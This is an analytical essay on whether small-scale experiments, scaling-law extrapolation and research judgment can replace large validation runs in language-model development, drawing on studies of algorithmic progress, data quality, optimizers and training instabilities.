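# Can research judgment and theory replace large-scale validation runs in AI research?

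## What a validation run is for, and what could replace it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers train it on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that its predictions come closer to the text that actually follows. The loss measures how far off the predictions are. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For an ordinary model, it is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Laboratories constantly look for changes that lower the loss without more compute, such as a different network layout, better-filtered data, or a new rule for adjusting the parameters.

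Suppose a team has found such a change, and it lowers the loss of a model with 500 million parameters. The model the company plans to release has 25 billion parameters and will train on fifty times as much text, so training it will take about 2,500 times the compute. Does the team need to do a large run before it adopts the change?

Many laboratories pay for validation runs, which are training runs at or near the intended final scale that check whether an idea from small experiments still works. They do so because small-scale results have misled them before. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas fail at small scale but work at large scale. For example, training a model to reason at length before it answers would probably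 have been a waste of time on something as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

If someone could reliably predict the results of large validation runs, laboratories would save a lot of money. Whether this is possible also matters for the forecast that automated researchers could sharply speed up AI progress using only the computing hardware their laboratory already has. If they too must wait for large runs, that forecast looks much weaker.

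### The experiment ladder

Between the first small test and the final run, teams use a ladder, a series of model configurations of increasing size. At each size, or rung, they run ablations, experiments that change one component and leave the rest alone. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes the company's ladder in unusual detail. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, in this case 23.4 billion of 501 billion parameters. The rungs below it ranged from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. Within any given ablation, Reflection kept the ratio of tokens to parameters the same on every rung.

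The team first trained its existing recipe on each rung and fitted a scaling law to the results, which is a formula (usually a power law) that relates loss to compute. It then trained the modified recipe and used the formula to estimate how much compute the existing recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. The compute-equivalent gain, which Reflection calls compute efficiency, is that estimate divided by the compute the modified recipe used. If the modified recipe reaches a certain loss with 10²¹ FLOP and the existing one needs 3 × 10²¹, the gain is 3x, equivalent to tripling the compute budget. The gain may not still be 3x at a thousand times the compute, and most of the difficulty comes from that uncertainty.

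Reflection adopted a change if it produced a reliable gain across rungs without hurting training stability or scores on other tests. The team counted only differences above 5%, since random variation between runs could produce smaller ones. It found little signal in models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters. Occasionally it combined many proposals and trained a model at the next-largest rung with all of them, partly to learn early how the changes interacted.

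The datasets also have to be scaled down for a small run. Beam's final run repeated some datasets many times. A small run needs fewer tokens and would use the same data only once, so a small, high-quality dataset would look better than it would in the large run, which has to repeat it. Reflection therefore shrank each dataset in proportion to the run. The best hyperparameters also change with model size. These are settings a team chooses before training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters), and a good idea looks bad when tested with the wrong ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that small models are far more sensitive to these settings than larger ones, and they attribute much of the bad reputation of small experiments to poor tuning.

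When tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. Lourie and colleagues calculate that a single run at 1 billion parameters therefore uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, or 65,536 runs at 4 million. By the same arithmetic, Reflection's 6-billion-parameter run used roughly a fifteenth of the compute of its final run, and its 0.5-billion-parameter run about one two-thousandth, if the ratio of tokens to parameters was the same at every size.

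Reflection reports that Beam's final performance matched the prediction from the ladder, over four orders of magnitude in compute and with no rung between 6 billion and the target. That is a real success for prediction, though by the company's own account. Because the prediction was for the recipe as a whole, it is still unclear whether each adopted change kept its gain at full size. Some gains could have shrunk while others grew. Beam also used far less than frontier compute, the amount used to train the largest models of the day. By the six-times rule, it used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while Epoch AI estimates 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

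### How a laboratory divides its compute

Final training runs take a small part of the research budget. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, based on press reports of the company's spending and Epoch's own estimates of what each released model cost to train. Part of that total is a guess, because the reports gave a research cost that OpenAI had spread over "multiple years", and Epoch assumed this meant two. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) then repeated the analysis for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public.

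Two groups of researchers with inside access have measured the computing used to develop AI models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts the hours that graphics chips (GPUs) spent on Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) does the same for a speech model called Moshi.

| Developer or model | What the figure covers | Share of final runs | Source |
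|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | R&D compute spending, 2024 | 9.6% | Denain and Wu |
| MiniMax | R&D compute spending, late 2024 to autumn 2025 | 22.6% | Denain and Wu |
| Z.ai | R&D compute spending, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% | Denain and Wu |
| Olmo 3 | GPU hours, without synthetic data generation | 17.8% | Morrison and colleagues |
| Moshi | Compute over the research project | under 4% | *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* |

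The company figures measure spending, and experiments usually keep chips less busy than a final run does, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending. The MiniMax figure is also uncertain. It drops to about 12% without the Hailuo family, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only estimate loosely. Still, very different methods give similar results. Olmo 3's total is high partly because of the stages after pretraining, the long first phase on general text. For pretraining alone, experiments and failed runs took 68.5%.

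None of these sources separates validation runs from other spending outside the final runs, which includes synthetic data, debugging, small experiments and models that never ship. The OpenAI estimate does set an upper limit, though. If the year's final runs took a tenth of R&D spending, the other nine tenths could have paid for at most nine more sets of those runs, and only if the researchers did nothing else with their chips. A laboratory with hundreds of ideas to test therefore cannot give each one a full-size run.

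OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, although its final run was smaller. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving users. Anthropic seems to devote a larger share to R&D. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66% of compute spending in the first half of 2026. The estimate does not separate experiments from final runs.

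### Theory, curve fits and judgment

Theory, scaling-law fits and research judgment might each replace a large validation run. Theory might do so where someone can derive mathematically how a change behaves as a network grows. A scaling-law fit extends a curve from small runs to large ones. Research judgment, which people in the field also call taste, is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Researchers develop it by seeing many ideas succeed or fail, and an AI system could in principle acquire it the same way.

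In practice these mix, as in a dispute over the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. The original transformer placed its normalization layers, which keep the signals inside the network at a steady size, after each processing step ("post-norm"). Other researchers moved them before each step ("pre-norm"). Experiments gave conflicting results. According to Lourie and colleagues, the field took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm, and did so only after a theoretical analysis in 2020 explained why it makes the start of training more stable.

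Lourie and colleagues then recovered the same answer from models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, using about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs. The fitted curves alone were not enough to choose between pre-norm and post-norm. When each design had its own irreducible loss (the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes), the extrapolation predicted that post-norm would eventually win, at sizes far beyond those tested. When both designs shared one value, pre-norm stayed ahead. The team used judgment to choose pre-norm, because it was easier to tune and scaled better in the range they had measured. They also knew the accepted answer beforehand, which makes this weaker evidence than a blind test.

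### Fewer runs, smaller runs, or none

"Replacing" large runs can mean quite different things, and people tend to use evidence for a modest version to support an ambitious one.

The modest version of the claim is that prediction reduces the number of large runs. Say that one in ten candidates holds up at scale and that each test takes a full run. A researcher who can weed out bad candidates until one in three holds up will get more than three times as many usable ideas from the same hardware. Perfect prediction would give ten times as many, which is the limit because every idea the laboratory adopts still needs its own run. Bundling many changes into one run, as Reflection does, raises that limit but doesn't show which of them produced the result.

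A bigger claim is that prediction can shrink the runs, so that a test at a thousandth of the final compute can replace one at a tenth. Researchers disagree about how small the runs can be. Reflection learned little from models below 0.5 billion active parameters, whereas Lourie and colleagues found regular scaling laws at 4 million, provided that they tried hundreds of hyperparameter settings at each size. Their result covers changes to the model with the data held fixed. When the data change, two models with the same loss may no longer have the same abilities, so a small model's loss is not a safe guide. This restriction is serious because better data may account for much of the recent improvement in language models, as Epoch AI suspects in its essay on software progress.

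In the boldest version, prediction makes large runs unnecessary. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes a limiting case that it credits to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. An infinite supply of automated minds could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, and thought would then fully replace computing hardware. Forethought adds that nobody could do this in practice. It would hardly be prediction either, since the minds would be carrying out the same run, only very slowly. A realistic case would need theory or judgment so dependable that a company would stake its final run on an idea nobody has tried at anything near that size.

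### The sceptic's argument

The dispute matters most for software-only acceleration, the idea that AI progress could get faster and faster through better algorithms and data while the stock of hardware stays fixed. Forethought, which thinks such an acceleration plausible, puts the sceptic's intuition in plain words: "You need to actually run the experiments to know what works." Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

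1. The largest gains depend on scale. They are worth far more at high training compute than at low, or appear only there.
2. Nobody can predict such gains from below, whether by theory, by scaling-law fits or by judgment.
3. Hardware limits the number of large runs.
4. So, with hardware fixed, more research intelligence soon stops helping.

The word "large" in premise 3 needs some care. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that 1 million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous runs on the scale of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. Runs of that size are no longer scarce, but runs near the current frontier still are. Forethought's sceptic sets the threshold at around 1% of a laboratory's compute. A laboratory can do at most about a hundred runs of that size at once, however good its algorithms become.

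Forethought replies that over the past ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This evidence is less decisive than it looks because the frontier kept rising throughout that decade. If premise 1 is right, ideas that researchers already had kept gaining value because the runs got bigger. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would lose most of that benefit.

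## How an improvement's value can change with compute

The sceptic first claims that the largest gains depend on scale. A gain depends on scale whenever the old and new methods have scaling laws with different slopes, and a few lines of algebra give the size of the effect.

Suppose that after training with C FLOP the old method has a reducible loss of a·C^(−α), and the new method has one of b·C^(−β). The numbers a and b set the height of each curve, and the scaling exponents α and β set how fast the loss falls as compute rises. The compute-equivalent gain f(C) compares an old-method run that used C with a new-method run that reached the same loss using only C/f(C). Setting the two losses equal gives

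$$a\,C^{-\alpha} = b\,(C/f(C))^{-\beta}$$

and solving for the gain gives

$$f(C) = (a/b)^{1/\beta}\,C^{1-\alpha/\beta}$$

When the exponents match, the power of C is zero, so the gain is the same at every scale. The gain grows with compute if β is larger than α, and if β is smaller it shrinks until the new method is worse than the old one. This assumes that both methods have the same irreducible loss. If the old method's were higher, the new method could reach some losses that the old one could not reach with any amount of compute, and the gain at those losses would not be finite.

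Small differences in the exponents matter a lot. Suppose α is 0.05, β is 0.06, and the new method has a gain of 0.8x at 10¹⁸ FLOP, meaning it needs 1.25 times as much compute as the old method. With these exponents, the gain rises with the sixth root of compute, so the new method breaks even near 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a million times the starting point, the gain has grown tenfold, to 8x.

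A team that tested this idea only at 10¹⁸ FLOP would find a reducible loss about 1.3% higher than without it, and would probably drop it. A team with runs at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP would measure roughly 0.8x, 1.2x and 1.7x, and could guess where the trend was heading. So scale dependence does not by itself make a large run necessary. A large run becomes hard to replace when the slopes are too close to tell apart in small, noisy runs, or when the trend changes above the largest scale tested.

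In the formula, C is the old method's compute. If the new method gets the 10²⁴ FLOP instead, it matches an old-method run of about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the same two curves give a gain of 12x. The transformer figures below use the new method's compute.

### Small gains that overlap

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of about 22,000 over roughly a decade. They fitted a statistical model to published results. In that model, efficiency improved with the date but did not depend on the size of the run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) then ran experiments, reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, to find out which innovations accounted for that reduction.

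They started from a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and swapped one component at a time for an older version, retuning the learning rate each time. They then compared how much compute each variant needed to reach the same, fairly high, loss. Switching from pre-norm to post-norm multiplied the compute needed by 1.87. Replacing AdamW, a common rule for updating the parameters, with an older and simpler rule multiplied it by 1.67. The factor was 1.44 for replacing rotary encoding, a newer way to represent the order of the tokens, with the original scheme, and 1.17 for replacing a newer activation function (the nonlinear step inside each layer) with an older one. The learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

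These gains overlap. Based on the separate measurements, reverting four components should have produced a 3.55x loss, but when the team reverted all four at once, the loss was only 1.33x. The team also compared the modern transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory), an older network design that reads text one token at a time. The transformer's measured advantage was 7.9x, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7x. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component does worse in a modern system than it did in its own time, as a Model T engine would in a modern car.

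The measured overlap depends on the method. The 1.33x and 7.9x come from fitted scaling laws, while individual training curves give 2.7x and 5.9x. Both methods show some overlap, which is a good reason for a laboratory to train with its changes combined, as Reflection did, rather than just multiply the results of its ablations.

The team did not test mixture-of-experts, better datasets or better tokenizers (the software that cuts text into tokens). Published estimates of their gains are about 2x, 3x and 1.6x, respectively. Including them brings the total to about 76x, still 290 times smaller than the figure from Ho and colleagues.

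### The transformer's growing advantage

To look for gains that grow with compute, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at a dozen or more sizes each, all on the same web text. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017.

The fitted scaling exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a transformer with older components and 0.093 for the modern transformer. Given the exponents for the LSTM and the modern transformer, every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. The years of refinement between the two transformers barely changed the exponent, but even that small change would roughly double the gain over seven orders of magnitude of compute, so "scale-invariant" is only an approximation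 for these refinements.

The team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for training compute in 2023. At that scale, the switch from the LSTM to the early transformer gave a 352x gain. The 2022 Chinchilla correction to Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens contributed a further 3.7x. The team calculated this factor from a published scaling law and did not measure it. Scale-invariant changes contributed another 2.6x.

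Together these gains multiply to about 3,360x, and the paper uses logarithms to calculate each change's share of the progress. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88%, and the switch to the transformer alone accounts for 72%. The paper's November 2025 version gave a total of 6,930x and attributed 91% to the two scale-dependent changes. Ho and colleagues, who did not let the gain vary with scale in this way, had estimated the transformer's contribution at about 7x, or 20% of the progress.

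The weak point is that the 352x comes from extending a curve by about five orders of magnitude, since the LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI raised this objection to the earlier version. To test how much depends on the slopes, the team held the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed and changed the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, a change of less than 0.01. The total ranged from 485x to 35,860x, but the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress.

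The statistical error on the exponents is at most 0.001, but uneven tuning is a bigger concern. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper slope, in which case the transformer's advantage would grow more slowly with compute.

The 22,000x figure that the paper tries to explain is also uncertain. Epoch AI gives the underlying rate as 3x a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5x to 64x. The paper's figure for the unexplained remainder is also inconsistent with its annual rates. It puts the remainder at 6.5x, the ratio of the two totals, but its annual rates, 2.83x for Ho and colleagues and 2.1x for its own estimate, would leave more than 25x over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023. The transformer's steeper slope is believable, but the 3,360x figure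 is one point in a very wide range, and its rough agreement with the earlier estimate adds little support.

### How much of the progress needed larger runs

The transformer was already well ahead at small scale, so the 88% is not the share of progress that would have been lost without larger runs.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) compares two total gains from an earlier version of the results, 21,400x when compute rises as it did historically and 155x when it stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. On a log scale, about half of the progress would have been available without larger runs. Almost all of that half comes from the switch to the transformer, so by these figures a field confined to 10¹⁸ FLOP would have gained little from other improvements.

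The apparent speed of progress also depends on the method chosen as the baseline. Imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in how much compute each one uses, with every model larger than the last. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, relative to LSTMs, the efficiency of this series grows by about 63% a year. Relative to ordinary transformers it doesn't grow at all, because the gain stays at 2x. (That 2x may itself be wrong, since Forethought cites later studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts is larger and grows with compute.)

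Nobody in this example invents anything after the first model, yet one of the two baselines shows rapid progress every year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay on the same results, argues that the widely quoted estimate of efficiency doubling every eight months is mostly an effect of this kind. Its author guesses that changes to the learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, add up to less than 10x. The author admits to having no experience of training language models, but the experiments lend the guess some support.

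This supports the sceptic's suspicion that past progress relied on ever larger runs, but the most important innovation was worth having at every scale researchers used.

### A second attempt, with two small models

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view by a different method in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They sorted well-known innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or do harm at low compute. Using published results, they estimated gains of 20x to 50x for the transformer and 7x to 11x for mixture-of-experts, both compute-dependent. The two compute-independent changes with a measurable gain each gave a gain of about 1.7x.

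Josephson (2025), writing for the team in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, attributes "perhaps ~99%" of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent changes but does not show the calculation. Multiplying the team's published estimates and taking logarithms, as Gundlach and colleagues do, gives a share between 85% and 90%.

However, a large gain does not necessarily grow with compute. The 20x to 50x range comes from training costs in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, which don't show how the gain changes with compute. For that, the team relies partly on Droppo and Elibol's finding that LSTMs are more efficient than transformers at small sizes. That study tested speech models, whereas on text, Gundlach and colleagues found the modern transformer ahead by 7.9x at only about 10¹⁵ FLOP.

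Sanderson and colleagues also tested their classification by training scaled-down versions of GPT-2 at two sizes, for 50,000 steps each, and counting how many steps each variant needed to reach the baseline's final loss. Three of the changes concern attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to the ones before it. Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing some of its calculations, and sparse attention uses only some of the earlier tokens. FlashAttention does the same arithmetic as ordinary attention but makes better use of the chip's memory, so it saves time and hardly affects the compute-equivalent gain.

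| Change | Team's classification | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Compute-independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary encoding | Compute-independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Both, with FlashAttention | Compute-independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |

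The two compute-dependent changes made the smaller model worse and had almost no effect on the larger one, a shift in the direction the team expected. Neither improved the larger model, so these results don't show whether either change would become beneficial with more compute.

The other rows are harder to reconcile with compute independence. A compute-independent change should have a similar gain at both sizes, but the combined gain fell by almost half, from about 3.5x to 1.80x, when the model roughly doubled in size. Josephson reports the 3.5x gain for a model of 165 million parameters, but in the paper that figure is for the smaller model, which has about 50 million.

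Some of the numbers also conflict with each other. In the larger model, the baseline reached a loss of 3.542 on held-out text. Sparse attention clearly beat it, at 3.418, and multi-query attention beat it slightly. Under the paper's definition, a method that reaches the baseline's final loss within 50,000 steps has a gain of at least 1x, yet the paper lists both methods below 1x. If the losses are right and the gains wrong, sparse attention was harmful in the smaller model but helpful in the larger one, and the experiment supports the team's thesis more strongly than it would with the listed gains. Either way, two small models are too few to establish how a gain behaves at the scale of a validation run.

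### Better data as a rival explanation

Neither team tested changes to the training data, which Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, thinks are the main cause of recent progress. He compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Qwen3, a model family that Alibaba released in 2025. Their architectures and training setups are almost identical, but Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, which are much closer to the tasks people use to test models. Laboratories also pay heavily for such material. Millidge puts the annual revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, at around $1 billion each.

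The comparison is confounded because Qwen3's dataset was also much bigger, and training on more tokens takes more compute. Millidge says he has no detailed evidence. To settle the matter, he proposed training a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on both 2022 and 2025 data, with the same compute throughout.

Patel and Han (2026) later ran something close to this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a public model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models with different combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered crawl of the web. Since losses on different datasets are not comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

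Newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0x, and newer recipes gave 3.7x. As with the transformer's components, the gains did not multiply. Their product is about 44x, but the joint improvement was 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because their effects on benchmark scores roughly add up, but the compute-equivalent gains clearly overlap.

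This is compatible with the results of Gundlach and colleagues, because the comparison starts in 2019, when GPT-2 was already a transformer and the largest architectural change of the period had already happened. Among the smaller changes that followed, data quite plausibly mattered more. The two projects also measured different things. Filtering the web for educational text helps a model answer exam questions, but might do much less to reduce its loss on ordinary web pages.

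The 12x may also not carry over to large models. Patel and Han suspect it would shrink, because a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text while a large one can absorb almost anything. Strict filtering also increases data repetition, which Reflection had to allow for. Forethought cites work that found filtering helpful at low compute and harmful at high compute. In the formula, this is the case where β is smaller than α. In that case, a laboratory that chose its filters using small models could make its largest model worse.

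If the gains from data did hold at scale, they would strengthen the case for prediction. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past dataset improvements look like things automated researchers could find by running ablations. The experiment does not show whether small ablations would be enough.

There is even less evidence about post-training, the later stages that teach a pretrained model to follow instructions and to reason. Gundlach and colleagues leave it out, though they cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about as much as a 10x increase in pretraining compute. Forethought thinks it likely that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers depends strongly on scale, since a model must solve some of the problems before training has any successes to reinforce. Nobody has measured how the gain from this reinforcement learning changes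 with compute. Epoch AI observes that models kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little. This suggests that recent progress came from something other than scale, such as better data, because gains that grow only with larger runs cannot explain it.

### When a growing gain is visible early

Gundlach and colleagues warn that a shortage of compute could limit both the value of scale-dependent improvements and their discovery, because small runs may not reveal them. Their two main examples differ in whether small runs would reveal the improvement.

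Small runs were enough to show that the transformer's advantage would grow with compute. The advantage was already large at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and the difference in slope was visible within the small range of compute available to the team. However, the team made this comparison in hindsight, using tuning recipes that took the field years to work out.

The correction to the split between parameters and tokens would have been far harder to notice. According to the paper's formula, it was worth almost nothing around 10¹⁹ FLOP but 3.7x at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. A team that compared the two rules at 10¹⁹ FLOP would have had no reason to prefer either one.

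## Cases where small experiments misled researchers

Most stories about misleading small experiments show only that a large run's result surprised someone. The sceptic's argument depends on results being unpredictable, meaning that no experiment or analysis costing much less than the run could have revealed them. A laboratory can respond to a failure that it merely didn't foresee by doing better small experiments next time, but if failures are unpredictable, it has to keep paying for large runs.

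It is hard to tell in hindsight whether a small experiment could have predicted a failure. Once a team knows what went wrong, it can usually think of a small test that would have caught the problem, but beforehand it would have had to pick that test out of hundreds. The case that a failure was predictable is stronger if a suitable method already existed, or if a method devised afterward has since predicted another failure.

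### Optimizers that lose their lead

An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of training data. AdamW has been the usual choice for years, although many papers describe rivals that supposedly train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten rivals against AdamW on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The Chinchilla amount of training data is about 20 tokens per parameter, and they used one to eight times that much.

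Much of the claimed advantage came from a badly tuned AdamW. Many earlier papers had copied their AdamW settings from GPT-3, and changing the learning rate alone made training up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. An optimizer called Sophia was also claimed to be twice as fast as AdamW. Its developers did tune AdamW's learning rate, but the comparison was still flawed because their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than usual. Wen and colleagues found no significant speed-up from Sophia in models below 500 million parameters.

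No rival optimizer achieved more than a 1.4x speed-up over a well-tuned AdamW, measured by the number of tokens each needed to reach the same loss. The fastest ones, including Muon, Soap and Kron, transform each layer's update as a whole matrix, whereas AdamW adjusts every parameter separately. Their speed-up was largest at 130 million parameters, fell to roughly 1.3x at the next two sizes, and was only about 1.1x at 1.2 billion. The matrix operations can add up to 10% overhead to each step even when implemented well, which may cancel almost all of a 1.1x saving in tokens. At 1.2 billion parameters, models trained with Muon and AdamW also averaged nearly the same score on ten benchmarks, 66.98 for Muon and 67.15 for AdamW.

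A team that tested the Muon optimizer only at 130 million parameters would have overestimated its advantage in larger models. But a team that tested a few sizes could have noticed the advantage shrinking, without a frontier run. Wen and colleagues fitted scaling laws to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data.

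That prediction may be wrong. The team trained nothing above 1.2 billion parameters, and at that size it took the optimizers' settings from a fitted formula, which it checked with a full search only for AdamW. If the formula suited Muon less well, part of the decline is a tuning error, and theory about how settings should change with model size might correct it. The speed-up also rose with the amount of data per parameter, so a forecast depends on how a laboratory plans to increase both model size and data per parameter. Muon led at low data ratios, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times the Chinchilla amount.

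Even the ranking at small scale can depend on the experimental setup. Semenov and colleagues ran a similar comparison at the same time and found that the optimizers AdEMaMix and Mars beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to Semenov's smaller batches, which favour optimizers that average out noise. They also warn against comparing optimizers partway through a run to save compute, because the loss curves can cross several times as the learning rate falls towards the end.

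### Exploding attention scores in Kimi K2

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon. In earlier experiments with a model called Moonlight, Muon had substantially outperformed AdamW. Moonshot says on its Kimi website that scaling up from Moonlight led to persistent instability.

The trouble was in attention, which multiplies a query vector by a key vector for each pair of tokens to get a score, called a logit, and then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. If some scores become very large, almost all the weight goes to a single token and training can break down. In Moonshot's experiments this happened more often with Muon than with AdamW, and the company found that existing remedies, including normalizing the queries and keys, were inadequate. According to *QK Clip*, a post about the remedy Moonshot developed, the problem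 appeared when the team tried to scale Muon to hundreds of billions of parameters.

The new remedy shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys when the attention scores get too large. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens with this remedy and had no loss spikes. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a later large model whose developers adopted the same remedy to control the growth of attention scores under Muon.

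Moonlight gave little warning of what would happen in a much larger model, but researchers at Google DeepMind had already found a way to study such failures with little compute. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu et al., 2023) examines the same runaway growth of attention scores, which had appeared in a vision model with 22 billion parameters. The team reproduced it in far smaller language models by raising the learning rate. A score depends on the product of a query and a key, so it can grow with the square of the weights, and the team suspects that this is why growing weights cause the fault. Normalizing the queries and keys, which had fixed the fault in the large vision model, also worked in the small language models.

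They then recorded the largest attention score at step 2,000 of 100,000 for models of several sizes at each learning rate. Every run in which this score exceeded 10,000 later diverged, meaning that its loss blew up. They used a curve through these measurements to predict that a 4.8-billion-parameter model with a learning rate of 0.01 would also exceed 10,000 and diverge. The model did diverge when they trained it, and its largest score was close to the value on the curve.

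The team also used trends in small models to look for a little-documented fault. The AdamW optimizer divides each update by a measure of recent gradient size plus a tiny constant, normally 10⁻⁸, which prevents division by zero. (A gradient indicates which way to move a parameter and how strongly.) Gradients shrank as models grew. In the largest runs they were about as small as the constant, which made the updates too small. Reducing the constant to 10⁻¹⁵ lowered the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model trained at a very high learning rate.

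So some failures that seem to need a large model can also appear in a small one under stress. But Wortsman and colleagues used AdamW, so their results don't show that the same test would have revealed Moonshot's problem with Muon. The prediction they confirmed was for the next model size up, a much smaller increase than Moonshot's. They also studied slow divergence, while sudden spikes in the loss can have other causes. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) includes a test of Muon on a 160-million-parameter model, whose attention scores did not explode. But that model normalized its attention, which may have hidden the fault.

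Nobody predicted Moonshot's failure. The growth of the scores was probably predictable, but nobody has shown that small runs would have led to a remedy that worked.

Some teams now run long pilots specifically to find such faults. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. Its developers ran two pilots, stopped after 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, before a main run of 11.8 trillion. The pilots together used about a third as many tokens as the main run, so they still took substantial compute. In the second pilot, two layers distributed tokens very unevenly among their experts, although the average over all layers looked normal. The developers used the pilots to remove problems and did not try to extrapolate scores from them. They argue that when a question involves the architecture, the data and the training software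 together, a study that could settle it takes as much compute as the full run.

Larger models can also train much like smaller ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a model family unrelated to Kimi K2, compares four models that differ almost tenfold in size and include both ordinary and mixture-of-experts designs. Their developers scaled the hyperparameters together and trained on 22 trillion tokens, and the models' normalized loss curves were nearly identical.

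### A fit that pointed the wrong way

Small mixture-of-experts experiments were sound, but extrapolating from them misled researchers. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) fitted a formula in which loss falls as a power of the number of experts, and the benefit shrinks as the underlying model grows. This suggested that the method would matter less and less, although the formula still predicted a benefit beyond 900 billion parameters and so gave no reason to reject the method at the sizes of the time.

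Later fits found the opposite. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, concluded that the advantage over ordinary transformers widens with model size and training budget. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) also found a growing advantage. A law fitted to more than 300 models predicted a gain of over 7x for a model with 17.5 billion parameters, and training that model confirmed the prediction.

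The main difference is probably the data. The 2022 study varied model size and the number of experts but kept the dataset fixed. As a model grows on a fixed dataset, lack of data limits it more, and the extra parameters from experts help less. In practice, laboratories train larger models on more data. Krajewski and colleagues also varied the size of each expert and found that the usual choice, making each expert as large as the layer it replaces, was almost never the best.

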